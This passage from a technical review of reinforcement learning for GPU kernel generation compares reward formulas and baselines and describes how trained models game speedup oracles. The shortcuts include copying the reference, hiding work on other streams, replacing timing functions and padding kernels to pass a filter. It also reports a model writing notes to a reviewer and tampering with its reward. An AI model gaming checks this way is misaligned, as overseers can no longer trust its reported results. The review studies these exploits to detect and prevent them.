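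The ReLU program that returned its input unchanged had a measured speedup of 374, which the same calculation shows is impossible for a real kernel. In fp32, that task's matrix takes up 6.4 billion bytes, and a real kernel must read and write all of it. This takes at least 3.8 milliseconds on an H100. PyTorch takes 6.97 milliseconds, so a real kernel can be at most about 1.8 times as fast.

The limit has to be based on the least work the task requires, which can be much less than the reference does. On the KernelBench task with the diagonal matrix, for example, CUDA-L1's program scales the rows directly and runs 64 times as fast as the reference. A limit based on the reference's full multiplication could wrongly reject it. Even a correct limit catches only extreme cases. If PyTorch runs at a tenth of the hardware's peak, a shortcut can show a ninefold speedup and stay within the limit.

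Cheng and colleagues build a simpler version into MooreEval, which treats an abnormally large speedup as cheating and scores it −1, the same as code that does not compile. This is safer than rewarding the speedup, but a single cut-off for all tasks would either reject the diagonal-matrix kernel or allow a 60-fold "speedup" of ReLU. Li and colleagues' second measurement on another GPU removes anomalous timings, but a program that hides its work on another stream will look just as fast on the second GPU.

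### Choosing the baseline

Even a genuine speedup depends on what the oracle compares the kernel with. In its default eager mode, PyTorch runs a network's operations one after another. Its compiler, `torch.compile`, can first fuse operations and generate new kernels, so it has often already made the improvements that a model trained to write kernels finds.

Liu and colleagues measured this for DR. KERNEL, which they trained at 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows what share of attempts at KernelBench's Level 2 tasks were correct and reached the stated speedup.

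| Model | 1× eager | 1.2× eager | 1× compiled | 1.2× compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR. KERNEL, 8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| DR. KERNEL, 14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 3.0% |

A quarter of the larger model's attempts beat eager PyTorch by at least 20%, but fewer than one in fifty beat the compiler by that much. The shares for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fall steeply, to 3.6% and 3.0%. Most of the drop therefore comes from the stronger baseline rather than from DR. KERNEL's training.

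Liu and colleagues also measure their headline result against the eager baseline. With extra rounds of feedback, 31.6% of the 14B model's final kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline, and choosing the best kernel from all rounds raised this to 47.8%. Both figures are above GPT-5's 28.6%, but GPT-5 had at most three rounds.

`torch.compile` is sometimes an easier baseline to beat than eager PyTorch. CUDA-L1's median speedup was 1.42 over eager PyTorch and 1.72 over `torch.compile`, and the gap was wider on Level 1, at 1.28 and 1.99. Compiling must have slowed down many of these references, perhaps because a single operation leaves nothing to fuse. Li and colleagues also compared their programs with CUDA Graphs, which record a series of launches and replay them with little work for the CPU. The median speedup over this baseline was only 1.20. A builder can run all three versions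 of each reference once and use the fastest as the baseline.

Mahmud and colleagues use the original sequential program as the baseline. Their model's kernels for C programs have a geometric mean speedup of about 11, but that compares a GPU with a CPU, so it is a poor measure of kernel quality.

The baseline matters less for training than it seems, because all rollouts in a group share one reference. A faster baseline divides all their speedups by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. It still changes how much speed counts relative to correctness and which kernels cross a speedup threshold.

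### Turning a speedup into a reward

The published formulas pay for speed only if the kernel is correct, because otherwise training would favour programs that skip the work. They differ in how much they pay. Writing s for the speedup of a correct kernel:

- Baronio and colleagues pay 0.3 + s.
- Liu and colleagues pay 1 + s, but count s only up to 3.
- Mahmud and colleagues pay log₂ s, limited to between −0.5 and 4, so the reward stops growing at 16 times the baseline's speed. They also subtract half the run time's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A kernel whose times vary by 10% loses 0.05, about as much as it would lose by being 3.5% slower.
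- Yang and colleagues pay 0.5, or 1.0 if s is above 1.05.
- Cheng and colleagues pay 1 plus a bonus proportional to s − 1, up to a cap. A kernel slower than PyTorch gets no bonus and no penalty.

The table shows the rewards for different speedups, without Mahmud and colleagues' variation penalty. The last column is for a model that can either write a safe kernel, which matches the reference's speed and works 90% of the time, or attempt one ten times as fast. It gives the success rate at which the faster attempt earns the same average reward, if failed kernels compile but fail every test.

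| Formula | 0.5× | 1× | 1.1× | 2× | 10× | Success rate needed at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 45% |
| Mahmud and colleagues | −0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34% |

An uncapped linear reward encourages risky attempts. Under Baronio and colleagues' formula, an attempt at a tenfold speedup is worthwhile even if it fails eight times out of nine. This suits a model whose users will generate many kernels and keep the best, but not one that gets a single attempt. The linear formula also overstates large gains. Going from 1 to 2 times the reference's speed adds 1 to the reward, as does going from 9 to 10 times, but the first saves half of the reference's run time and the second saves about 1% of it.

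A logarithm pays the same amount for each doubling. This keeps some incentive at high speeds and reduces the pull of rare extreme results.

A threshold gives the model nothing extra for going beyond 1.05 times the reference's speed, or for improving a kernel from 0.2 to 0.9 times. A kernel whose true speedup is 1.05 will get a reward of 0.5 or 1.0 by chance, but ordinary noise hardly affects the rewards of kernels far from the threshold. Cheng and colleagues' bonus similarly gives no credit for improvements that stay below 1, which matters early in training, when many correct kernels are still slower than PyTorch.

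Capping the speedup also limits the damage from an undetected shortcut. In the earlier group with the ReLU shortcut, two correct kernels at the reference's speed and five failures, the uncapped formula gave the correct kernels an advantage of −0.37. Under Liu and colleagues' capped formula, the shortcut scores 4, each correct kernel 2 and each failure 0. With GRPO's usual division, their advantages are +2.12, +0.71 and −0.71. Training still reinforces the shortcut, but it now reinforces the correct kernels too instead of discouraging them.

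Li and colleagues instead apply their cap after subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, limiting the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. They justify 1.5 by saying that a speedup of 1.5 is already a significant achievement, but the limit applies to standard deviations, not speedups. GRPO then normalizes the scores again within the group, so if one kernel scores higher than seven equal ones, its advantage is +2.65 with or without the limit. The limit helps in groups with several different scores, where it stops one extreme value from shrinking the differences between the others.

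### Speed in the prompt and in the code's appearance

GRPO uses speedups only to update the model. Li and colleagues also put them in the prompt. Each prompt contains two earlier kernels with their measured speedups, and the model must explain why one is faster before writing a better kernel. A sampling rule favours fast examples but takes the two from different speed ranges, so that the model has a difference to explain.

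Before any reinforcement learning for speed, their model had a median speedup of 1.09 on KernelBench. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 1.33, and GRPO with the examples raised it to 1.42. When they chose the examples at random, the median was only 1.21, lower than with no examples.

Mahmud and colleagues add a reward for code that looks fast. They sorted existing kernels for each task by measured speed and trained a small network to score the fastest quarter above the slowest. Its only inputs are features extracted from the source, such as whether neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses and how many threads each block has. On KernelBench, their model reached a geometric mean speedup of 6.41 with both rewards, 4.3 with the measured reward alone and 3.7 with the network's reward alone. Scoring a kernel with the network needs no GPU, and it gives the model some guidance on speed even when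 the kernel fails. But the model can learn to raise the score without making the code faster, for instance by choosing a block size that scores well whether or not it suits the task.

### Different rewards for the plan and the code

TritonRL's model plans a kernel in its reasoning, then writes the code. The plan may determine the kernel's speed, while the code determines whether it works, so Woo and colleagues reward the two parts differently. The reasoning tokens receive the speedup, capped at 2, and the code tokens receive 1 if the kernel is correct and 0 otherwise. The model writes the code to fit the plan, so penalizing correct code for a slow plan would discourage good programming.

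In a group of four kernels, one might be correct and twice as fast as the reference, one might be correct but half as fast as the reference, and two might fail. Their plans score 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.625. Woo and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the slow kernel's plan gets −0.125, and training discourages it. The code scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so the same kernel's code gets +0.5, and training reinforces it.

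This does not help a good plan whose kernel fails because of a bad index, although Woo and colleagues give that case as a reason for the method. An incorrect kernel has a speed reward of 0, so its plan gets −0.625 however good it was. Woo and colleagues reduce the effect by multiplying the plan's part of the update by 0.1, which also keeps the plans stable while the model learns to implement them.

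Splitting the reward improved speed only slightly and had a clearer effect on correctness. With split rewards, the model wrote a kernel faster than PyTorch for 36% of Level 1 tasks within ten attempts, compared with 29% to 35% for six models trained with one combined reward for all tokens. When Woo and colleagues rewarded both parts for speed, the figure was 33%, with no change in correctness. With the full weight on the plan instead of 0.1, it was 31%. These differences amount to a few tasks out of 100 in what appear to be single training runs.

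### Correct kernels that speed up nothing

Even with accurate timing, a model can still produce lazy optimizations, in which it writes a real kernel only for a trivial part of the task. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a kernel for a summation over channels and left everything else unchanged. Such a program is correct and passes the check for kernel launches, but it runs at about the same speed as the reference.

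Liu and colleagues noticed the problem during training. On Level 2, the share of attempts at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. AutoTriton, trained for correctness alone, shows the same pattern, with 30.6% of attempts reaching PyTorch's speed and 9.2% reaching 1.2 times that speed.

Baronio and colleagues responded to lazy optimization by banning PyTorch's functional operators. Liu and colleagues left those operators available and considered two hypotheses about what in the training caused the problem.

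The first was instability. One program generates the rollouts and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, which can make the updates erratic. Liu and colleagues took the geometric mean of the ratio between the two probabilities over each response, and kept the response only if that mean lay between 0.999 and 1.001. They also rejected any response in which even one token's ratio was below 0.0001. Training became much steadier, but the share of kernels reaching 1.2 times PyTorch's speed still plateaued at about the same level.

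This test does not completely rule out instability because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, opposite errors cancel in a geometric mean. If one token has a ratio of 10 and another has a ratio of 0.1, they average to 1, and the response appears to have no error. Their own filter ignores the direction of each error. Without this filter, the share of MusaCoder's kernels that beat eager PyTorch by more than 10% fell from 15.0% to 13.1%, and average correctness fell from 88.6% to 80.8%. Instability can therefore reduce speed somewhat, though in their case it reduced correctness more.

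The second hypothesis was that the reward itself favours lazy kernels. Under 1 + s, a lazy kernel at the reference's speed earns 2.0 and a fused kernel at 1.3 times that speed earns 2.3. A failed kernel earns nothing, and a fused kernel is harder to write. Fusing therefore earns a higher average reward only if it succeeds more than about 87% as often as the lazy approach (2.0/2.3). A model that is still learning to fuse operations will rarely be that reliable.

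### Paying for the share of GPU time

Liu and colleagues changed the balance by measuring how much of the program's GPU time its generated kernels take up:

PR = time in generated kernels / total GPU time

reward = 1 + min(s, 3) + PR, for a correct kernel

In the lazy example above, the generated kernel took 0.014% of the GPU time, so PR is 0.00014. In another program, which fused most of the operations but kept PyTorch's convolution, the generated kernels took 86.15%. The table applies these shares to the two hypothetical kernels.

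| | Without PR | With PR |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy kernel at 1.0× | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fused kernel at 1.3× | 2.30 | 3.16 |
| How often fusing must succeed, relative to the lazy approach | 87% | 63% |

The difference is even larger when every kernel in the group works. DR. KERNEL compares each rollout with the average of the others, so if seven are lazy and one is fused, the fused kernel's advantage rises from 0.30 to 1.16.

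When most kernels are lazy, they also dominate the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore discard many of them before the update. They keep a kernel with probability

(PR − 0.3) / 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1

A kernel with a share below 30% never counts, one at 35% counts half the time, and one above 40% always counts. This gradual cut-off worked better than discarding everything below 30% and keeping the rest.

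With the full recipe, the 8B model's share of Level 2 attempts reaching 1.2 times PyTorch's speed rose from 5.6% to 20.0%. The 5.6% was measured after the model's warm start, so the increase reflects everything that followed, including multi-turn reinforcement learning, the check for shortcuts and the stability filter. The evidence for the profiling terms comes from a separate comparison of training curves, in which the stability filter alone did not raise the performance ceiling, but adding the time-share reward and then the sampling filter did. Liu and colleagues call this improvement substantial but give no figures for it.

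The final results suggest that the recipe reduced lazy optimization without removing it. Of the 8B model's attempts that were at least as fast as PyTorch, 43% were at least 1.2 times as fast. The figure was 30% for AutoTriton, 52% for the 14B model and 61% for GPT-5. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B model's figure was 64%, but far fewer of its attempts matched PyTorch's speed, so training added many more small speedups than large ones.

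### Can a model game the time share?

A kernel can take up more GPU time by being slow. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term outweighs this effect, because PR can never exceed 1. But when a program is slower than PyTorch, its speedup is also between 0 and 1, so the two terms are about the same size.

Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds, and 8 of those are spent on a convolution. One program keeps PyTorch's convolution and fuses the rest into a kernel that takes 1 millisecond. A second program does the same fusion but also replaces the convolution with a Triton version that takes 12 milliseconds.

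| | Total time | Speedup | PR | Reward | Chance of surviving the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the convolution | 9 ms | 1.11 | 0.11 | 2.22 | 0% |
| Replaces the convolution | 13 ms | 0.77 | 1.00 | 2.77 | 100% |

The second program earns more than the first, even though the second is slower than PyTorch and the first is faster. The filter makes matters worse by discarding the only useful program. In general, a correct program that does everything in its own kernels earns more than 2.0 however slow it is, so it earns more than a lazy one that runs at the reference's speed.

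Useless work is a different matter. If a program spends N milliseconds in PyTorch and G in its own kernels, and the reference takes T, then

s + PR = (T + G) / (N + G)

Adding idle time to G lowers this sum whenever N is less than T. For an almost purely lazy program, N is about equal to T, so the sum stays at about 1 however much idle time it adds. The reward alone therefore gives no reason to pad a kernel, but the filter does. A lazy program that never counts without padding always counts if it adds idle time equal to two thirds of the reference's run time, because its share then reaches 40%.

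Liu and colleagues report no such behaviour, and the increase in genuinely fast kernels shows that it did not dominate training. Developers could check for it by comparing time share with speedup in the trained model's kernels. Many programs with a time share near 1 and a speedup below 1 would be a warning sign.

Giving the time-share bonus only to programs faster than the reference would remove most of the incentive. The slow convolution would then earn 1.77, and the modest improvement would still earn 2.22. The filter would need a matching exception for any program with a clear speedup, whatever its time share. However, a model could no longer earn the bonus for a complete but slow implementation, which might have been a useful first step towards a fast one.

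## Detecting shortcuts while training runs

No oracle catches every shortcut, so trainers also need to notice when a missed shortcut starts to spread. Even a shortcut that is rare at first can spread quickly, because GRPO gives its largest advantages to rollouts that earn reward when the rest of their group fails.

### One shortcut and fifteen failures

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task with a pass-or-fail reward. Fifteen fail, and one passes by calling PyTorch to get the right output, a call the oracle doesn't detect. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is the square root of 1/16 × 15/16, or 0.242. The shortcut's advantage is (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or +3.87, and each failure gets −0.26. If seven of the other attempts were genuine, correct kernels, half the attempts would pass, and the shortcut and the seven kernels would each get +1.

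| Rollouts that pass, including one shortcut | Shortcut's advantage | Shortcut's advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | +0.94 |
| 2 | +2.65 | +0.88 |
| 4 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 8 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | +0.06 |

A shortcut that appears in 1% of attempts will appear in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, usually only once per group. If it grows to 10% of attempts, it will appear in 81% of groups. Each instance then gets a somewhat smaller advantage, but training reinforces the shortcut in most groups instead of a few.

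Baronio and colleagues use this effect to explain why their 7-billion-parameter model kept copying the reference and never learned to write kernels. The kernels it wrote itself failed, so the copies were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation increased their advantage.

### Weak models and hard tasks

If this explanation is right, a shortcut should spread faster in a weak model than in a strong one trained on the same tasks. Within one model, it should spread first on tasks the model rarely solves, and slow down as genuine solutions become common. A shortcut that spreads just as fast on tasks the model usually solves, or without the division, would be evidence against the explanation.

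As evidence, Baronio and colleagues report that the stronger QwQ-32B did learn when they switched to it. But they also began giving copied references a reward of 0, so the model's strength may not be the only reason for the improvement. QwQ-32B also took a shortcut, using PyTorch for the convolutions in Level 2 tasks. This fits the prediction about difficulty, because convolutions are hard to write.

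Another, simpler explanation is that the shortcut received a higher reward. Under Baronio and colleagues' reward, an undetected copy of the reference scores higher than a genuine but slower kernel, so even a model that often writes correct kernels can learn to copy.

Strong models also take shortcuts. Tehrani and colleagues, who trained GPT-5, list six kinds they observed, including kernels whose output the program ignores and optimized branches that never run. They do not report how often these occurred or on which tasks. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, the checks rejected 14.5% of the submissions from AI agents for exploiting the test.

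Woo and colleagues tested six general-purpose models, from Qwen3-8B to the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and their results suggest that the task matters more than the model's strength. On Level 1, between 70% and 83% of each model's first attempts were valid, meaning they passed the syntax and functionality checks, compared with only 5% to 16% on Level 2. Part of this gap comes from the conflict between the prompt and the judge's rules on Level 2. The models had not been trained against this oracle, so the figures measure how common shortcuts are before training, not how fast they spread during it.

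Dividing by the standard deviation is probably not essential either. It makes a lone shortcut's advantage almost four times what it would be in an evenly split group, but the ratio is still nearly two without it. Liu and colleagues trained DR. KERNEL without the division, and their run still stalled early when they turned off the check for shortcuts.

A direct test would train one model against an oracle with a known loophole, once with the division and once without. The experimenters would group the tasks by the model's initial success rate and plot the shortcut rate for each group. None of these projects reports such an experiment.

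### Comparisons from training

Liu and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence that undetected shortcuts harm training. They started two runs from the same 8-billion-parameter model after its warm start, with the same algorithm, three turns per attempt and otherwise identical settings. In only one run, the oracle checked whether programs launched a Triton kernel and gave no reward to those that never did. They then evaluated both models with the check on. The share of Level 2 attempts that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped rising after about 50 steps in the run trained without the check, but kept rising and ended higher in the run trained with it.

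Since only the check differed, it is the likely cause of the gap, although each curve appears to come from a single run. Liu and colleagues do not report how common shortcuts became in the unchecked run, so we can only infer from its stalled score that they took over. The evaluation used the same check as the training, so shortcuts that the check misses, such as a Triton kernel that copies PyTorch's result, would count as successes for both models.

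In finished models, Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the kernels AutoTriton wrote for Level 1 tasks were shortcuts, compared with 1.7% for the 14-billion-parameter DR. KERNEL. AutoTriton's training gave a reward of 0 to code without Triton's marker line, but a program can include that line without ever calling the kernel. Both models were tested on the same tasks with the same detector, though they differ in size, starting model, training examples and reward. The result is consistent with a weak check teaching shortcuts, but the other differences could also explain it.

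Woo and colleagues compared two specialized models, AutoTriton and KernelLLM, with their base models, using ten attempts at each of the 100 Level 1 tasks. Both wrote more functionally invalid kernels than their base models did. The comparison holds the starting model, tasks and judge constant, but it doesn't separate the effects of different parts of training. KernelLLM learned only from worked examples, so no reward can explain its increase. AutoTriton had both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and either could be responsible.

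Some of the increase in functionally invalid code may also come from the order of the checks. The syntax check runs first, so a program that delegates its work and also lacks the marker line counts as a syntax failure. If training teaches the model to add the line, the same delegation counts as functionally invalid. Woo and colleagues report that the specialized models wrote more valid code overall as well as more functionally invalid code, so fewer programs must have failed the syntax check.

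The measured shortcut rate depends heavily on the detector. Liu and colleagues' check flagged about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 kernels, while Woo and colleagues' stricter verifier rejected 35% of AutoTriton's first attempts and 68% of KernelLLM's. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same detector.

### Signals to monitor

The most useful signal is how often kernels that earned reward fail a stricter oracle that never contributes to the reward. At regular intervals, trainers can run a random sample of rewarded kernels through this second oracle and plot the share that fails. The second oracle might use new input distributions, repeated runs, a record of library calls and a different judge. A constant share may only mean that the second oracle is stricter. If the share rises along with the training reward, the model is learning something that only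 the training oracle accepts.

Checking only a sample of kernels limits the GPU time needed. At roughly 7.5 minutes per kernel, estimated from KernelAudit's logs, 200 kernels would take 25 hours on one GPU, or about three hours on eight. If none fail, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5% (at 95% confidence). The sample should include kernels from both the training tasks and the benchmark, because a shortcut may work only on the tasks where the model learned it.

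A second curve should show the shortcut rate by type. Liu and colleagues published a total for the 14-billion-parameter DR. KERNEL, whose rate on Level 2 fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. A total can hide a change in methods, though, if one shortcut disappears while another replaces it. *SOL-ExecBench* provides the kind of breakdown that would reveal this:

| Type of exploit | Kernels | Share of all submissions |
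|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision, then converting the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| All flagged submissions, including rarer types | 589 | 14.5% |

These submissions came from agents solving problems, so they do not show how the rates change during training. A fixed list of shortcut types also misses new ones. Tehrani and colleagues address this by letting their judge, another copy of GPT-5, label a program as an unknown kind of shortcut. If that label becomes more common, trainers should read those programs and perhaps add a new type. Plotting the rates separately for easy and hard tasks would test Baronio and colleagues' explanation.

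Speedups should be monitored task by task, because an average over many tasks can hide a sudden jump on one. Li and colleagues use such jumps to trigger their language-model check. But a copied reference runs at PyTorch's speed, so it causes no jump and instead adds to a growing cluster of speedups very close to 1. Lazy optimization produces the same cluster, so someone has to read the code to tell the two apart.

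People should read a random sample of the rewarded kernels as well as those that the automatic signals select. If a shortcut appears in 5% of rewarded kernels, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including it, but only a 39% chance if the shortcut appears in 1%. Rare shortcuts are easier to find by reading the fastest kernels, the kernels that the two oracles disagree about, and the first successes on tasks the model had never solved before.

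Human reviewers also make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's reviewers dismissed some correct automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed training environments (sets of tasks and the procedures that score them) stayed in use too long. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. A kernel project could require a second reviewer to agree before anyone dismisses a warning.

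Signs of instability are also worth plotting, though they measure a different problem. Kevin's responses began to open erratically before they turned into nonsense. Baronio and colleagues tracked these openings with a "Not Okay" ratio, which began to rise around step 48. The ratio takes almost no compute to track, but it depends on one model's habit, so another model would need its own version. Liu and colleagues tracked more general measures, including the size of the updates and the entropy (how random the model's choice of tokens is).

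None of these measures reliably detects shortcuts. A model can copy the reference while its prose looks ordinary and its updates stay small and steady. Liu and colleagues' filter made their training measures more stable but did not eliminate lazy optimization, so a stable run is not evidence that the model is learning the intended task.

### Patching the gate or going back

Once trainers find a shortcut, they first have to fix the oracle so that it no longer rewards the shortcut. Asking the model in the prompt not to use it may not work, as Li and colleagues found with programs that hid work on extra streams. Before resuming training, trainers can rescore saved rollouts with the repaired oracle to see how far the shortcut had spread and whether the new rule rejects genuine kernels.

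The repair also has to cover stored results. Tehrani and colleagues' training system saves each kernel's evaluation result and reuses it when the model writes the same program again, even if the comments or formatting differ. Over three weeks, about 16% of the programs matched a stored one, which saved 227.6 hours of evaluation. In such a system, a stored shortcut would keep earning its old reward after the repair unless someone cleared the affected entries. Shortcuts also need to be cleared from stores of example kernels. Li and colleagues put fast earlier kernels into the prompt, so a shortcut with a high measured speedup could be shown to the model again.

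A model may keep using a shortcut even after a patch stops the shortcut from earning a reward. Suppose the model uses the shortcut in 90% of its attempts at a task, and 6% of its genuine attempts succeed. After the patch, only 0.6% of all attempts earn a reward. With groups of 16 attempts and a reward of 0 for every failure and shortcut, 91% of groups contain only zeros and produce no update. If an earlier version of the model used the shortcut in only 1% of attempts and its genuine attempts succeeded equally often, only 38% of its groups would produce no update.

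When one of the patched model's groups contains a genuine success, that kernel gets +3.87 and each shortcut gets −0.26, so training can make shortcuts less common. But this happens in fewer than one group in ten. Scoring shortcuts below other failures, as Yang and colleagues do, provides a signal more often. In a group with 14 shortcuts and two kernels that don't compile, each shortcut would get −0.38. But the two broken kernels would each get +2.65, so training would replace the shortcut with code that doesn't compile.

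Cheng and colleagues turn groups in which every attempt failed into repair tasks, with the oracle's feedback in the prompt. This method could help remove a learned shortcut, but they designed it for hard tasks in general and do not test it for this purpose.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, avoids most of this unlearning. The checkpoint should come from before the shortcut began to spread, which may be long before anyone noticed it. Trainers can find it by running saved checkpoints on the same tasks and scoring them with the repaired oracle. If the shortcut rate rose steadily, a binary search over 30 checkpoints needs about five evaluations. The restarted run also needs the repaired oracle, because the shortcut may already exist at a low rate and would otherwise spread again.

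Anthropic used this approach in February 2026, when it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these behaviours appeared and changed the environments to keep the model from learning them again. The company gives no figures for how well the restart worked.

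The notes also show why removing the affected tasks may not be enough. Anthropic believes the model learned to write them in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer, but it then wrote them elsewhere too. Deleting the original environments would have stopped the reward there without directly changing what the model did on other tasks. In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments chosen because models could exploit them. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its own reward and attacked outside systems, behaving worse than it had before that training. This result shows what heavy exposure to such environments can do, and a single kernel shortcut may have much milder effects.

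Removing a task makes most sense when the task itself is faulty. Tehrani and colleagues dropped KernelBench tasks that a model could solve by filling the output with a constant or by doing nothing. No gate can require real work on such tasks, because the correct answer doesn't need any. If the tasks are sound but the oracle is weak, deleting every affected task could leave an easier training set, since shortcuts may be most common on hard tasks. Trainers can instead suspend those tasks and return them after repairing the oracle. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged environments only once they were fixed.

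The best response depends mainly on how far the shortcut has spread. If it accounts for 1% of rewarded kernels and genuine kernels are common, a patch will probably be enough. If it dominates the hard tasks, continuing from the damaged model may waste more compute than returning to an earlier checkpoint. Both options take less work if the shortcut is detected early. Anthropic detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to exploit its rewards only late in training, and has since been building tools to monitor for such behaviour.

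### Training against the detector

Every repair changes which shortcuts are rewarded. Suppose a group of 16 contains one shortcut that the detector catches, one that it misses and 14 ordinary failures. If caught shortcuts and failures all score 0, the missed shortcut gets an advantage of +3.87 and everything else gets −0.26. Training then favours whatever the detector misses, even if the model has no information about the detector.

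Shortcuts of this kind in kernel projects include the copying kernels that Yang and colleagues' model learned to write and the unused kernels in AutoTriton's programs. The first case is stronger evidence because Yang and colleagues observed the behaviour develop during training, whereas AutoTriton may have learned it from its worked examples.

A falling shortcut rate is therefore hard to interpret if it comes from the detector used in training. DR. KERNEL's drop from 20% to 3% could mean that the model wrote more genuine kernels, that it switched to shortcuts the check misses, or both. The growing share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch makes real improvement likely, but it doesn't measure how many undetected shortcuts remain.

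TritonRL's results are more reassuring, since its Level 1 scores barely changed under a different judge. None of these projects has compared using a detector in the reward with using the same detector only for monitoring, so the strength of this selection effect is unknown.

Trainers still have to add checks for known shortcuts to the reward, since continuing to reward those shortcuts would be worse. They can limit the selection effect by always keeping some checks out of the reward. Once a held-back check exposes a shortcut and trainers add that check to the reward, it no longer provides independent evidence, and they need a new one to hold back.

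## Judging what the trained model has learned

A rising reward shows that a model satisfies its oracle more often. To find out whether it also writes better kernels, an evaluator has to change something the oracle held fixed, such as the tests, the tasks, the hardware, the surrounding software or the number of attempts. If the model has become more competent, it should still outperform its own starting model after the change.

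Suppose training raises the share of solved tasks from 30% to 60% under the training oracle. If a stricter test gives 25% before training and 52% after, most of the gain is real. If it gives 25% and 28%, the model has mainly learned to fit the oracle. The trained model's score on the stricter test must be compared with the score from before training, because a stricter test lowers every model's score.

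Among the models tested on kernels below, only Kevin, its single-turn counterpart and AMDKernelVault's final versions of Qwen3-8B are known to have trained on kernel rewards. Kevin and its counterpart are both based on QwQ-32B. Another version of Qwen3-8B had only the warm start. The rest are general models that the evaluators prompted without further training. Their developers don't publish full lists of training tasks, so some of them may have trained on kernels too.

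### Re-scoring under a stricter test

For KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues tested seven general models in May 2026. Each model got the usual KernelBench prompt and five attempts per task, without feedback. The evaluators kept the fastest correct kernel and timed it on an NVIDIA H200. They left out three tasks whose correct output is always zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared the standard scoring with a version that uses a faster PyTorch reference and adds the hidden input sets that exposed the ReLU shortcut. By default, PyTorch multiplies fp32 matrices without tensor cores. To speed up the reference, the researchers turned on a setting that lets PyTorch use tensor cores with a shortened number format called TF32, which is slightly less precise but can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast.

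GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. The table gives the results for all seven models with both changes. The last column covers only the tasks each model solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60 |
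| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47 |

Most of the fall in speedup comes from the faster reference, not from exposing shortcuts. On Level 2, the faster reference alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it by only another 0.03. On Level 1, which has fewer large multiplications, the hidden inputs lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then lowered it to 0.90. Across the benchmark, the faster reference cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 tasks. The hidden inputs exposed a wrong kernel on 35 tasks, only six of which were among those 59.

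The new comparison may be too harsh on some programs. In one Level 2 task, a matrix multiplication precedes four lightweight operations. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to NVIDIA's library and fused the rest, and the program ran at 0.21 times the reference's speed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication dominates the runtime even with TF32 speeding it up, so fusing the other operations saves little time. But by their own rough timings the reference takes about 0.95 milliseconds, so the program must have taken about 4.5 milliseconds, and a small saving cannot explain such a large slowdown. More likely, the program's multiplication ran without TF32, since the re-scoring replaced only the reference's timing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new baseline penalizes programs that call the library. Part of the fall to 0.88 may therefore come from programs that lack the line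 of configuration that turns on TF32.

Results in bf16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, support this reading. With the hidden inputs still in place, GPT-5.5 reached a mean speedup of 1.63 on Level 2 and 1.12 on Level 3, while its Level 1 result stayed at 0.90. Whether the model beats PyTorch on fused operations therefore depends on the number format. All these comparisons use eager PyTorch, which is usually easier to beat on such tasks than PyTorch's compiler.

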